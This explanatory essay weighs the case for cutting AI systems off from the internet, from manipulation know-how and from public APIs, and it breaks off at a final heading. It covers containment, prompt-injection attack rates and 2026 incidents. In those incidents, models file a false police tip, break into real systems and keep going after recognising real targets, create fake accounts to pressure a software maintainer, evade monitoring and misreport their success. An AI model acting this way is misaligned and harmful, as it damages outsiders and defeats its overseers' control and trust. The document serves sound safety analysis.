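# Risk arguments for restricting AI systems' internet access, ability to manipulate people, and programmatic control

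## The three restrictions and where they come from

Well before chatbots were common, some AI safety researchers advised developers to withhold three things from any powerful AI system: a connection to the internet, the knowledge of how to manipulate people, and an interface through which other programs could operate it. Companies that sell AI products followed almost none of this advice. In October 2026, two leading laboratories returned to part of it when they decided to disconnect the training and testing of their models from the internet.

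The physicist Max Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, an essay for TIME magazine, put the advice into a "Don't-do-list" for powerful AI. It has four items, each with a reason:

- Don't teach it to code, because coding helps a system to improve itself.
- Don't connect it to the internet. It should learn only the minimum it needs in order to help people, and not how to manipulate them or gain power.
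- Don't give it a public API, an interface open to anyone's software, because people with bad intentions could then use the system inside their own code.
- Don't start an arms race, because a race pushes every developer to put speed ahead of safety.

The warning about manipulation has no line of its own. It stands inside the internet item, as part of the reason for it.

Tegmark's stated aim was to avoid an "intelligence explosion", an idea he takes from the mathematician I. J. Good. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could design a better machine, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Tegmark expects the cycle to speed up as people drop out of it, with each round of improvement taking weeks or hours instead of the years human researchers need. The coding rule is part of that argument. The arms-race rule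 is about how companies and states behave, and no engineer could build it into a system. The remaining three rules, on the internet, manipulation and the API, are restrictions that a developer can place on a single system.

Tegmark described the list as the start of a summary of "conventional past wisdom", though he cited nobody for the individual items. He then wrote that the industry had broken every rule on it. He thought the heads of the AI companies meant well, but that commercial and geopolitical pressure made it hard for any of them to hold back alone.

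In *Connecting AI to the internet is a big mistake* (Tegmark and Fridman, 2023), a podcast conversation from the same month, Tegmark covered much of the same ground and added some history. He said many safety researchers had warned for years against teaching an AI system to write code and against letting it visit websites, download things by itself and talk to people. He also retold a joke by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. People used to call Yudkowsky stupid for worrying, because developers would obviously keep a really strong AI off the internet, in a box where they could study it, but the developers then made chatbots. If the joke is fair, sceptics once thought isolation was so obvious a precaution that they cited it as a reason not to worry.

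### Basic terms

Training produces a model by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model does its task well. Language models, the kind behind chatbots, learn to predict the next word in a sequence. Deployment follows training and is the stage when people or programs use the model. A developer can restrict a model at one stage and not the other. For example, a model may learn from billions of copied web pages in training but be unable to open live pages in deployment, or it may train in isolation from the internet and then be sold with a web browser attached.

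An AI agent carries out a task by taking a series of actions with tools, such as a browser or a program that runs code, whereas a plain chatbot only answers in text. Textbooks use "agent" more broadly. In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) counts anything that perceives and acts as an agent, even a thermostat.

Programmatic control means operating an AI system through software, with no person typing. The software sends requests to the model through an application programming interface (API) and uses the replies. Another AI system may have written the software.

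Containment, or boxing, means limiting the channels through which an AI system can affect the world or learn about it. Bloom and Multicore, in *AI Boxing (Containment)*, describe the usual setup as a powerful system that can interact with the world only through limited communication with a human contact. They say it is difficult both to stop the system from reaching the world and to keep it from persuading its keepers to release it. It is disputed whether any box could hold a system more capable than its keepers. The idea recently returned to public debate. Landymore (2026), in *Godfathers of AI Say Models Are So Out of Control*, reported in October that two of the scientists often called the godfathers of AI had signed a letter asking for an international body to set containment measures.

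### Russell and the rule about human psychology

The TIME essay does not attribute the warning about manipulation to anyone, but in the podcast Tegmark credited it to Russell, who teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-wrote a standard AI textbook. By Tegmark's account, Russell had argued for some time that developers should never teach AI anything about humans, especially human psychology and how to manipulate people. Tegmark called this the most dangerous kind of knowledge to give an AI system. He said the system could learn all it needed about curing cancer, but nobody should let it read the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's book on cognitive biases.

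The three restrictions do not match Russell's own writing well. *Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019) sets out three principles for a safe machine: its only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and it learns about them from human behaviour. Russell wrote that a machine that knew nothing about what people want would be of no use to them. Because people do not choose with perfect rationality, the machine also has to allow for this when it infers their preferences from their choices.

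Russell's 2022 essay illustrates the point with a chess player who makes a mistake and loses. A machine that assumed perfect rationality might conclude that the player wanted to lose. Russell wrote that the machine must take account of the actual cognitive mechanisms of humans to avoid such conclusions. The book Tegmark would keep from the machine covers a similar subject.

The fear behind the rule, though, is certainly Russell's. In *Human Compatible* he described the algorithms that choose what people see on social media, which companies set to maximise the chance that a user clicks. According to Russell, such an algorithm does better by changing the user's preferences until they are easier to predict than by learning what the user likes and supplying it. Since people with extreme political views tend to click more predictably, the algorithm can push users toward those views. Russell also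 blamed these algorithms for the resurgence of fascism, which is a much larger claim than this mechanism alone can support. In 2022 he warned that, because human preferences change with experience, a machine whose task is to satisfy them might gradually change them into ones that are easier to satisfy.

Tegmark may have been reporting a talk or a private conversation. He and Russell knew each other's views well enough to publish an article together in 2014, with Frank Wilczek and Stephen Hawking. But a total ban on knowledge about people would rule out the kind of machine that Russell wants to build. A narrower rule that would suit both of them is that a system may learn what people want and where their reasoning fails, but developers should not train it to change what people want. The social media case also counts against a ban on teaching AI systems psychology, since a social media algorithm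 can learn it from clicks without being taught.

### Capability, access and motivation

A developer can make a system safer by intervening on its capability (what it can do), its access (what it can reach, and who or what can reach it), or its motivation (what it aims at). For example, a system won't defraud anyone by email if it can't write a convincing message, has no way to send one, or pursues no goal that the fraud would serve. Bloom and Multicore likewise list physical isolation, limits on what goes in and out, and motivational control as separate methods.

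The internet rule stops the system from reaching websites and services, while the rule against a public API stops other people's programs from reaching the system. Both limit access but leave the model's skills and aims unchanged. The manipulation rule limits capability and is meant to make the system less able to influence people, whatever its connections.

Tegmark's internet item combines the two, because the rule is about a connection and his reason for it is about learning. An AI can easily have one without the other. *The Last Invention of Man*, a short story Tegmark published in Nautilus in 2017, describes a secret team that builds a self-improving AI called Prometheus. For security, the team keeps Prometheus completely disconnected from the internet, but gives it a local copy of much of the web to learn from, including Twitter and much of Facebook. This arrangement follows the rule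 about connections but completely violates the one about manipulation. An ordinary program that watches flight prices is the opposite case, with an internet connection but no information about human weaknesses.

Access is easier to limit and check than capability. An engineer can remove a connection, confirm that it is gone, and restore it later. Knowledge of people is spread through nearly everything people have written, so a developer who wanted to leave it out would have to decide whether to exclude even novels. Yet the access rules depend on the capability rule, because people control the connections. This is Bloom and Multicore's second difficulty. Tegmark made the same argument in his conversation with Fridman, saying that skill at manipulation could eventually help AI systems persuade humans to let them escape whatever precautions are in place.

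Russell puts his hopes in the machine's motivation, which none of the three restrictions addresses. He wrote in *Human Compatible* that "we would be toast" if we had to take a highly intelligent machine as given and work out how to control it. He proposes instead a machine that is unsure what people want. It would have a reason to let a person switch it off, because the person would do so only if it were doing something wrong, which it aims to avoid. Tegmark also works on giving AI systems the right goals, but he admitted in the TIME essay that the field had no trustworthy plan for doing so and needed more time.

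People who want the restrictions and people who do not disagree mainly about whether a developer has good grounds to trust a system's aims. A developer who does gains less from giving up useful features, though outsiders may still abuse the system. Without such grounds, the developer needs some other protection and has to work out whether the restrictions would hold.

### Three routes to harm

Misalignment is a system's pursuit of something its developers or users did not intend, and it requires no malice. In a commentary on AI policy priorities published by New Hampshire Public Radio (2017), a passenger tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as fast as possible. The car does exactly that, and the passenger arrives covered in vomit and chased by helicopters. Tegmark compared the danger to the extinction of the West African black rhino, which people caused not because they hated rhinos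 but because they were cleverer and had other uses for the habitat and the horns. He expects a superintelligence, a system with general intelligence far beyond the human level, to be dangerous in the same way. With almost any open-ended goal, it would try to preserve itself and gather resources.

Misuse is harm done by a person who uses an AI system as a tool, and the system may work just as its makers intended. Tegmark's "nefarious actors" fall into this category. By April 2023 he could point to people who had set GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to work on self-improving AI with the stated aim of destroying humanity. The attempt failed, but it shows that some people will give a system such a task as soon as they can. Misuse and misalignment can also combine. Russell imagined a "Dr. Evil" who wants to take over the world but accidentally destroys it by deploying a badly designed system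 with its safety features removed.

In a hijacking, an outsider takes control of a system that someone else is using for an honest purpose. The system need not be faulty. In the 2017 radio commentary, the theft of data on about half of all Americans from the credit bureau Equifax was the basis for a warning that, without better security, attackers could turn any AI-powered technology against its owners. Language models have made possible a method that requires no break-in, called prompt injection. An attacker places text where the system will read it, such as on a web page, and the system treats the text as an instruction.

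The table rates each restriction against each route. These ratings are based on how each restriction would work if a developer managed to implement it, not on measurements.

| Restriction | Misaligned system | Misuse by a person | Hijacking by an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| No internet connection | Strong: few ways to act on the outside world | Partial: the user must carry the results out by hand | Strong: text on live websites cannot reach the system |
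| No teaching of manipulation | Strong: the system is worse at talking its keepers round | Strong: a poor tool for fraud or propaganda | Weak: the outsider can still take over, but gains less |
| No public API | Partial: fewer runs with no person watching | Strong: attackers cannot build the system into their own programs | Partial: fewer programs pass strangers' text to the system |

Tegmark's own reasons cover only part of this. He defended the API rule only as a guard against misuse, and it doesn't stop someone who has trained a model or obtained a copy of the weights. The case for the internet rule has grown since he wrote. His essay based the rule on what a system might learn, and the podcast based it on what a system might do. Neither mentioned hijacking, which gives a developer reason to limit connections even for a system with good aims.

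People who disagree about which danger is real can still support access limits. In *Etzioni on AI*, Etzioni (2026) described a debate with Tegmark about an incident in the summer of 2026, when an OpenAI system got out of its sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep a system's actions from affecting anything outside it. They disagreed about whether the cause was rogue AI or human error, but agreed that AI systems should get only the access they need, a rule that security engineers call least privilege.

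## The argument against connecting AI systems to the internet

Tegmark gave his internet rule one line of explanation, which is unlikely to convince anyone who does not already share his worry. A fuller version of the argument has four premises:

1. A powerful AI system may act in ways that nobody intended, or an outsider may turn it against its user.
2. A connection gives the system reach: it can get at information, accounts, money, computing power and people.
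3. Acts through a connection are fast, numerous and often irreversible.
4. Cutting the connection costs less than the harm this prevents.

If all four are true, developers should leave the connection out. But there are many kinds of connection, and a premise may be true of one and false of another. It helps to have four example systems in mind:

- A hospital's translation system, on a computer with no network. Staff bring it documents and take the translations away.
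- A research assistant that searches an offline copy of the web, made last month. It never contacts a real site.
- A question-answering system with live read access. It can search the web and open pages, but it has no logins and cannot fill in forms.
- A personal assistant with write access. It has its user's email password and payment card, and it can send, book, buy and delete.

Tegmark's rule permits the translation system and the research assistant and forbids the other two, but his worry about what a system might learn also applies to the research assistant.

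### Whether a system might misbehave

A little evidence is enough to show that an AI system may do something nobody intended. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), by the AI laboratory Anthropic, reports that the company's models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during four cybersecurity tests that were connected to the internet by mistake. In the same month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5.5 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. That rating can be right even though the incidents show that misbehaviour happens, because it concerns only the very worst outcomes.

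The other half of the premise is hijacking, a risk that does not depend on the system's aims. Even someone who thinks talk of AI goals is science fiction has to address it, and there are now many measurements of it.

### What a connection adds

A system can have information without an internet connection. A research assistant using web pages saved last month can find most of what one with live access can, except recent news and current prices. But a system needs write access to use accounts or spend money. If it can spend money, it can also rent computing power, and a copy running on a rented server may keep running after the developer has switched off the original. This is one concrete way a developer could lose control of a system. Write access also lets a system correspond with people, publish material for them to read, and hire them.

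A developer who gives an AI system read access to the live internet, rather than to an offline copy, also gives it a little write access. To open a page, the system has to send a request to whoever runs the site, and that request can carry information. Some links also do something when opened, such as confirm a booking or cancel a subscription.

One objection is that a chatbot without network access is still connected to the world through its users, who will send the emails it drafts and run the programs it writes. A popular chatbot with many millions of users therefore has a great deal of reach.

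A user is slower than a direct internet connection, though, and can refuse to do what an AI system suggests. How much protection this gives depends on how closely the user checks. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that users of AI agents tend to see only the final response. Most products do show a record of the agent's actions, but these records are so long and complex that people can hardly check them properly. An agent that asked for approval before every step would be about as safe as a chatbot with a careful user, but it would also be about as slow, and people use agents largely to avoid having to be involved in every step.

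A more radical objection is that internet access hardly matters for the systems Tegmark fears most, because the more capable a system is, the less access it needs to do harm. A very capable one could act through its users, or through the staff and computers of the company that built it. Some safety researchers conclude that a ban on browsing adds very little safety, and that a laboratory would do better to give a weaker model more access than to restrict a stronger one.

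This seems right as a warning against relying on disconnection alone, but it is less convincing as a reason to abandon disconnection. There may well be a period, perhaps a long one, when AI systems could do serious damage online but could not escape well-designed containment. Keeping them offline during that period would matter a great deal.

### Speed, number and reversibility

Software acts faster than people can watch, but the number of actions is probably the bigger problem, because a company that serves a million customers with one model is running a million copies with the same weaknesses. Human staff vary more, so a trick that fools one bank clerk will usually fail on the next. Dziemian and colleagues held a public competition to hijack AI agents and found attacks that worked repeatedly with minimal changes of wording. One group of near-identical attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 test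 scenarios and against nine different models.

The claim about irreversibility is true of only some acts. Shops give refunds, hotels accept cancellations, and Wikipedia's editors can revert a bad edit in seconds, but nobody can take back a leaked medical record or restore deleted files that have no backup. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the developer Reflection, describes a recurring contest in which attackers try to make agents do irreversible harm, such as stealing private data, destroying data or making unintended payments. Because the organisers chose these targets, the contest shows what an agent with write access could do wrong, but not how often it does.

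A developer can therefore weaken this premise without disconnecting the agent from the internet, by limiting it to actions that someone can undo. For a system with live read access, the main irreversible harm is a leak, which can happen only if the system holds private information.

### OpenAI's assessment of WebGPT

OpenAI had to weigh these risks in 2021, when it built WebGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that answered questions by searching the web and quoting what it found. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) includes a short section on the risks of live web access, which the model had during both training and use.

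WebGPT's developers warned that if the model could fill in forms, it might edit a Wikipedia article to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer. They trained the model with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. If the model happened to try such an edit, training would probably reinforce it, even if no human had demonstrated it.

"WebGPT: Browser-assisted question-answering with human feedback" judged the risk of side effects from the model's web access to be "very low", because WebGPT could only send queries to Bing and follow existing links, and had no direct way to edit anything. The paper accepted that a capable enough system might turn these small powers into larger ones, and cited a science fiction novel for the idea, but considered WebGPT far below that level. It also warned that much more capable models could be much more dangerous,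 and argued that the burden of proof for giving models web access should increase as they improve, "even at train time". Developers could also set tripwire tests to try to catch a model early if it starts to exploit its surroundings.

This was a reasonable judgement about a weak model with very little reach. Some safety researchers later objected that, whatever the risk from WebGPT itself, rewarding a language model for what it does on the live internet was a bad direction for the whole field, and that others would follow. Defenders replied that it is better to see models misbehave early, while the stakes are low. That defence works only if developers become stricter later, and Nakano and colleagues did not say what evidence would meet their rising burden of proof.

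The section also leaves out how web content might affect the model, covering only what the model might do to the web. *Navigating the Risks* (2024), a survey of threats to AI agents, pointed out that WebGPT did nothing to clean the text it took from websites. The system had no defence against text written to hijack its goal.

### Why reading is not harmless

Reading text from outside sources exposes a system to prompt injection. David C, a technical director at the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published in December 2025. A recruiter asks a model to score job applications, and an applicant with no access to the recruiter's system hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview.

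The weakness arises because a language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's question and the contents of a web page as one run of text, then predicts what should come next. Nothing inside the model marks which words are instructions to follow. Developers can train a model to give less weight to instructions in web pages, but this is learned behavior and can fail.

According to Anthropic, a web browser makes the problem worse in two ways. Any page can carry an attack, as can any advertisement, embedded document or script on it. A browser agent can also do many things useful to an attacker, including clicking buttons, filling in forms and downloading files.

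In one scenario that Dziemian and colleagues built, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. One of the messages is a fake marketing email containing an attack. If the attack works, the assistant marks another message, about an important contract deadline, as read and leaves it out of the summary. The summary looks normal, and the user misses the deadline.

David C suggests that designers of tool-using systems estimate the damage by asking what would happen in the worst case if an attacker had direct access to those tools. For the personal assistant, the attacker would have the user's email and payment card. For the question-answering system, the attacker could distort an answer or perhaps obtain something the user had typed. The offline research assistant can also encounter hostile text, since its copy of the web will include any attacks on the copied pages. But it has no way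 to send anything to the attacker, so the worst likely result is a bad answer.

### How often the attacks succeed

Dziemian and colleagues report the largest of these tests by number of attempts. In a three-week competition for $40,000 in prizes, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models from late 2025. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final response gave the user no clue. The other nine required only one of these conditions.

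VentureBeat reported later figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, and The Decoder, a technology news site, did the same for the newer Claude Opus 5. *INFUSE*, an October 2026 benchmark, also provides figures for 19 models, including some older and smaller ones.

| Source | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | 13 models in a public competition | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, depending on the model |
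| VentureBeat | Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment | 0% over 200 attempts |
| VentureBeat | Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface | 17.8% on a single attempt; 78.6% by the 200th, or 57.1% with safeguards |
| The Decoder | Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent | 0% across 129 scenarios |
| The Decoder | Claude Opus 5 on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan | 2.0% after 15 attempts |
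| *INFUSE* | 19 models of varied age and size | 19.6% on average |

These tests differ too much to rank the models, but they show that the setting matters at least as much as the model. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in one environment and gave way to most of the persistent attackers in another. In the competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall rate, and its rate was 16.2% when it operated a computer through its screen.

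The number of attempts also matters. If each attempt on Opus 4.6 had had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would have had a 79% chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries. Reaching that level actually took about 200 tries. Presumably some test cases were easy to attack and others were hard, so a single average can hide a few very weak spots. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes rose roughly in line with attempts for every model, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

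Their rates are too high in one respect, because competitors could see the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages a real attacker seldom has. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call the figures an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But the rates also leave out most of the hijackings that a user could have noticed, which makes them too low. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, roughly twice its official rate.

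The competition gives only weak evidence that smarter models are harder to hijack, and training seems to matter more than general ability. Across the 13 models, the correlation between attackers' success rates and scores on a test of graduate-level science was −0.31, which could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had similar science scores, but attackers succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini.

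Deliberate work has made models much more resistant to prompt injection. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for its successor, Opus 5. Anthropic listed injection resistance as the area of largest gain in its summary of Opus 5's behaviour as an agent. In September 2026 it reported that Opus 5.5 did as well or better on every injection test in its system card. This solves only part of the problem, because a model that is hard for an outsider to hijack may still be willing to help a user who means harm. According to the same card, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often of the models Anthropic compared in coding and computer use.

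The zero for browser agents is impressive, but the true rate may be higher. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of the attacks that a browser agent will meet, zero successes would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate of up to about 2.3%. Real attackers also choose their methods after seeing what fails. The remaining risk may be tiny for one person who visits well-known sites, but for a service whose agents read millions of pages a day, even one success in ten thousand attacks could regularly produce new victims.

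### Whether there will be a full fix

David C thinks there may never be a fix for prompt injection. He compares it to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form field meant for something else, such as a name. Programmers learned to prevent this by sending their own command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. This became normal practice after a decade of break-ins, and SQL injection is now rare.

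Language models have no such separation. Filters are a poor substitute, since an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. David C advises buyers to distrust any product that promises to stop prompt injection altogether. He thinks developers should assume that some attacks will succeed and limit what they can do, mainly with ordinary software controls around the model. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

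OpenAI came to a similar view the same month, when it admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Later results for Opus 5 show that attack success rates can fall very far without a full solution. These results are consistent with David C's claim, which is about eliminating the attack, but they make it more plausible that the remaining risk will be acceptable for many everyday tasks.

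### Whether disconnection is worth its cost

The last premise is a comparison, and it can be written as one. Let *p* be the probability of serious harm through the connection, *H* the size of that harm, *r* the share of it that disconnection would prevent, and *C* the value that users lose. Disconnection is worth it if

*r* × *p* × *H* > *C*.

People who argue about the internet rule often focus on different terms of this formula. Tegmark focuses on *H*, citing a survey in which half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. If extinction is at stake, a real reduction in the risk justifies almost any sacrifice. The researchers who think a ban on browsing adds little safety dispute *r*, arguing that a very capable system would find another way. For a present-day shopping agent, *H* may be an emptied bank account, and security teams can try to measure *p*.

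The usual objection to restricting internet access is that connected systems give more accurate answers. The results for WebGPT partly support this. It repeated fewer popular misconceptions than GPT-3, and its best version outperformed human writers on questions from people who wanted a simple explanation. But it also quoted some very unreliable sources. When asked whether someone who dreams of doing something and makes a wish will succeed, it replied that people can make a wish come true by the power of thought. Nakano and colleagues worried that citations made its answers look more authoritative than they were, so users might rely on them too much.

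But these gains came from reading documents, which a system can do offline from a saved copy. Nakano and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models made up fewer facts when they could retrieve documents. A live connection adds whatever has changed since the developer saved the copy. Those changes matter a lot for news, prices and newly discovered software flaws, but very little for history or organic chemistry. If the developer refreshes the copy every night, the system is at most a day behind on the pages it holds.

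Another objection is that a disconnected system is of little use. This is true of the personal assistant, which needs its logins to act on its user's behalf, but clearly not of the translation system. Most uses fall in between, and companies have commercial reasons to give their products every connection that rivals offer, even when a task doesn't require it.

The table applies the argument to the four example systems. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence above.

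| System | Might misbehave or be open to hijacking | Has reach | Acts fast and irreversibly | Disconnection is worth the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation system, no network | Yes, though an attack must arrive in a document | Only through its users | No, people carry out every act | Nothing to disconnect |
| Research assistant, offline copy | Yes, and the copy may contain attacks | Information only | No | Nothing to disconnect |
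| Question-answering system, live read access | Yes | Information, plus whatever its requests give away | Only if it leaks something private | Often yes if it handles private data, seldom if it does not |
| Personal assistant, logins and payment | Yes | All five kinds | Yes, unless its owner limits it to acts that someone can undo | Depends on the task and on what it could lose |

The argument against write access is strong, because write access is where a hijacked or misaligned system can do the most damage. But it is also what makes an agent useful, so removing it sacrifices the most usefulness. The argument against live read access is weaker than Tegmark's rule implies, at least for present systems that hold no secrets. It gets stronger as soon as a developer gives the system private files, because an attacker could then use a hostile page to steal them. For much of the work that only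 requires reading, an offline copy would avoid most of the danger, though its information would be a little less current.

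## What connected AI systems have done unasked

The argument against connecting AI systems depends on the assumption that a live connection turns an error into an act with no person in between. In 2026, several companies and a British government institute disclosed cases that help test that assumption.

### Forms filed on real websites

On the night of 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, filed a false tip with the Philadelphia police about a real unsolved killing. Anthropic had set the model to carry out tasks on randomly chosen websites, including the department's site for unsolved murders. The model filled in the site's witness form with an invented sighting near a street named on the page. The notification email went to a spam folder and no officer read it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026).

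Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or "submit anything destructive". Most people would call a false murder tip destructive, but the model had to judge that for itself.

This is a mild case of misalignment, but it directly supports the premise. Anthropic said Claude seemed to be producing example content for the task. If so, a practice answer reached a police department as testimony without the model having any bad aim. Had the model been offline, nobody would have seen that answer.

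The tip was one of several such cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026). Claude had also run commands on another organisation's server, reached data that a website had restricted, and bypassed the limits on its own tool for fetching pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, and Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. Novaknown adds that Anthropic's agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department form, and that the department processed none. In a related test, Anthropic told Claude to fill in forms and stop before the final step. Claude submitted several of them because, as people sometimes do, it wrongly expected another confirmation page.

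Anthropic called the real-world impact of these cases minimal. That seems fair, but in Philadelphia it was a spam filter and the department's rule that a person reviews tips that kept the impact small. Anthropic found the tip 72 days after the model sent it, while going through old test records. It told the police nine days later, on 7 October, as CBS News reported in *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police called the delay unacceptable.

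One false tip isn't enough to estimate how often a model filling in forms will do something like this. We would also need to know how many forms the models handled properly.

### Cybersecurity tests on live networks

Developers test whether a model could help an attacker by asking it to attack something. In a common kind of test, called capture the flag, the model has to break into a practice network and retrieve hidden data. Testers usually switch off the model's safeguards against hacking to measure what it can do, so they rely on the practice network being sealed.

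In some of its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected, and the models broke into real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) covered three incidents, and the company found a fourth in August.

| Model | Consequences | Response to signs that the target was real |
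|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Break-ins at outside organisations | Tried to abort the task, could not, and carried on |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Bulk download of a real company's user data; deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Harmful software ran on 15 real systems; access to a security company's database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
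| Internal research model | Break-in at one company | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

The stolen data, the deleted records, and the speed and number of the acts fit the argument against connecting AI systems. According to Anthropic, the research model scanned about 9,000 targets in a single run before it broke into one.

Neither the police nor the victims found out for themselves. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day it had identified three incidents. The first two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

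These incidents also show misalignment, but under unusual conditions. The models had instructions to break into something and lacked the safeguards that customers' versions would have. The incidents are therefore weak evidence about how a model behaves in ordinary tasks, such as booking a flight. Anthropic thinks this kind of misalignment is unlikely in ordinary use, and found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

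In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem with internet access it had enabled deliberately, as was standard in its cybersecurity tests at the time. In 9 of 43 runs of a capture-the-flag exercise, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, as Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

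UK AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions by AI models, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Researchers linked the actions to "a few connected behaviors", so these were not 19 separate failures. In the worst run, a model tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reported no real-world harm but still called the incident serious.

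The software's maintainer had not agreed to take part in a test and had no reason to expect an AI system behind the fake accounts.

### The intrusion on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models in tests that were meant to be offline reached the internet and intruded on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. OpenAI disclosed the intrusion on 21 July and later notified more than 100 organisations. Those organisations were not necessarily broken into, but the number gives some idea of how much work one failed test can create for outsiders.

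This incident is a third example of misalignment. In the Philadelphia and UK cases, the testers had given the models live access, and in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests someone had left it on by mistake. OpenAI had meant to withhold access, but the isolation failed. The incident supports the claim that live access is dangerous, but weakens the claim that a developer can reliably prevent it. It does not show how often isolation fails, because developers do not announce tests in which the models stay offline.

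The incident was useful mainly because it prompted others to look for incidents of their own. Anthropic, for example, began a review because of it, and might otherwise have learned about its incidents much later.

### The Binance theft

In the most costly case, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's November article *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*. Binance's own investigation, which Futurism reported on that month, described months of preparation, fake job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. Misalignment is not known to have played a part.

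In The Jerusalem Post's November article *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argued that the only new thing about the theft was that the AI tool belonged to the victim, Binance, whereas people usually worry about the attacker having one. The other steps needed no AI.

This is a case of hijacking. The loss revealed the theft, so finding it did not depend on a developer reading old records, as it did in the test incidents. It is unclear how much the AI tool mattered, because the thieves had prepared for months and might have found another way in. Tegmark's internet rule might not have helped. A tool inside a company can be dangerous through its access to the company's own systems, so the rule of least privilege fits this case better.

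### How often such things happen

The disclosures don't provide a rate for connected AI systems in general. Anthropic's July review found break-ins in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. The UK institute's figure of 9 in 43 is about one in five, nearly 5,000 times higher.

Anthropic's total includes every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and most of its cybersecurity tests are offline. Calculating a meaningful rate would require dividing by the number of runs that actually had a connection. The UK figure uses a proper total, but one so small that the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 10% to 35%, assuming the runs were independent. The figure also counts actions that did no damage and comes from a model that Anthropic considers an outlier for this kind of misbehaviour.

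The bigger problem is that companies can report only what they find, so a company that never looks will have a clean record. Anthropic's first review missed a set of test runs that also had internet access, including the fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, the records of what its models did, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It reported on 9 September that it had found no other case as severe. Nineteen days later it found the police tip, which was less severe but which a police department would still have wanted to know about. TNW's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* points out that legal duties to report an incident begin only when a company knows about it, and that finding out is expensive.

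In all the misalignment cases here, the developers or testers are also reporting their own failures. Anthropic has tried to reduce this reliance on self-reporting by giving METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to its transcripts and staff for a separate investigation.

Even an accurate rate from tests might not hold in ordinary use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six behaved worse in the tests, possibly because models infer the wrong purpose for a test. Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right purpose or a wrong one changed its results substantially, in opposite directions. A model that treats a test as purely about capturing a flag may act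 more recklessly than it would when working for a customer.

Evidence suggests that the risk is also present in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions in which agents wrote software. About 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success. Some agents merged code into a project's main version without authorisation or falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved it. None of this is as serious as breaking into a company, but 2% is a high rate for a product that people use every day. The study can give a rate because it includes uneventful sessions, which incident reports leave out.

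### Whether the engineering was to blame

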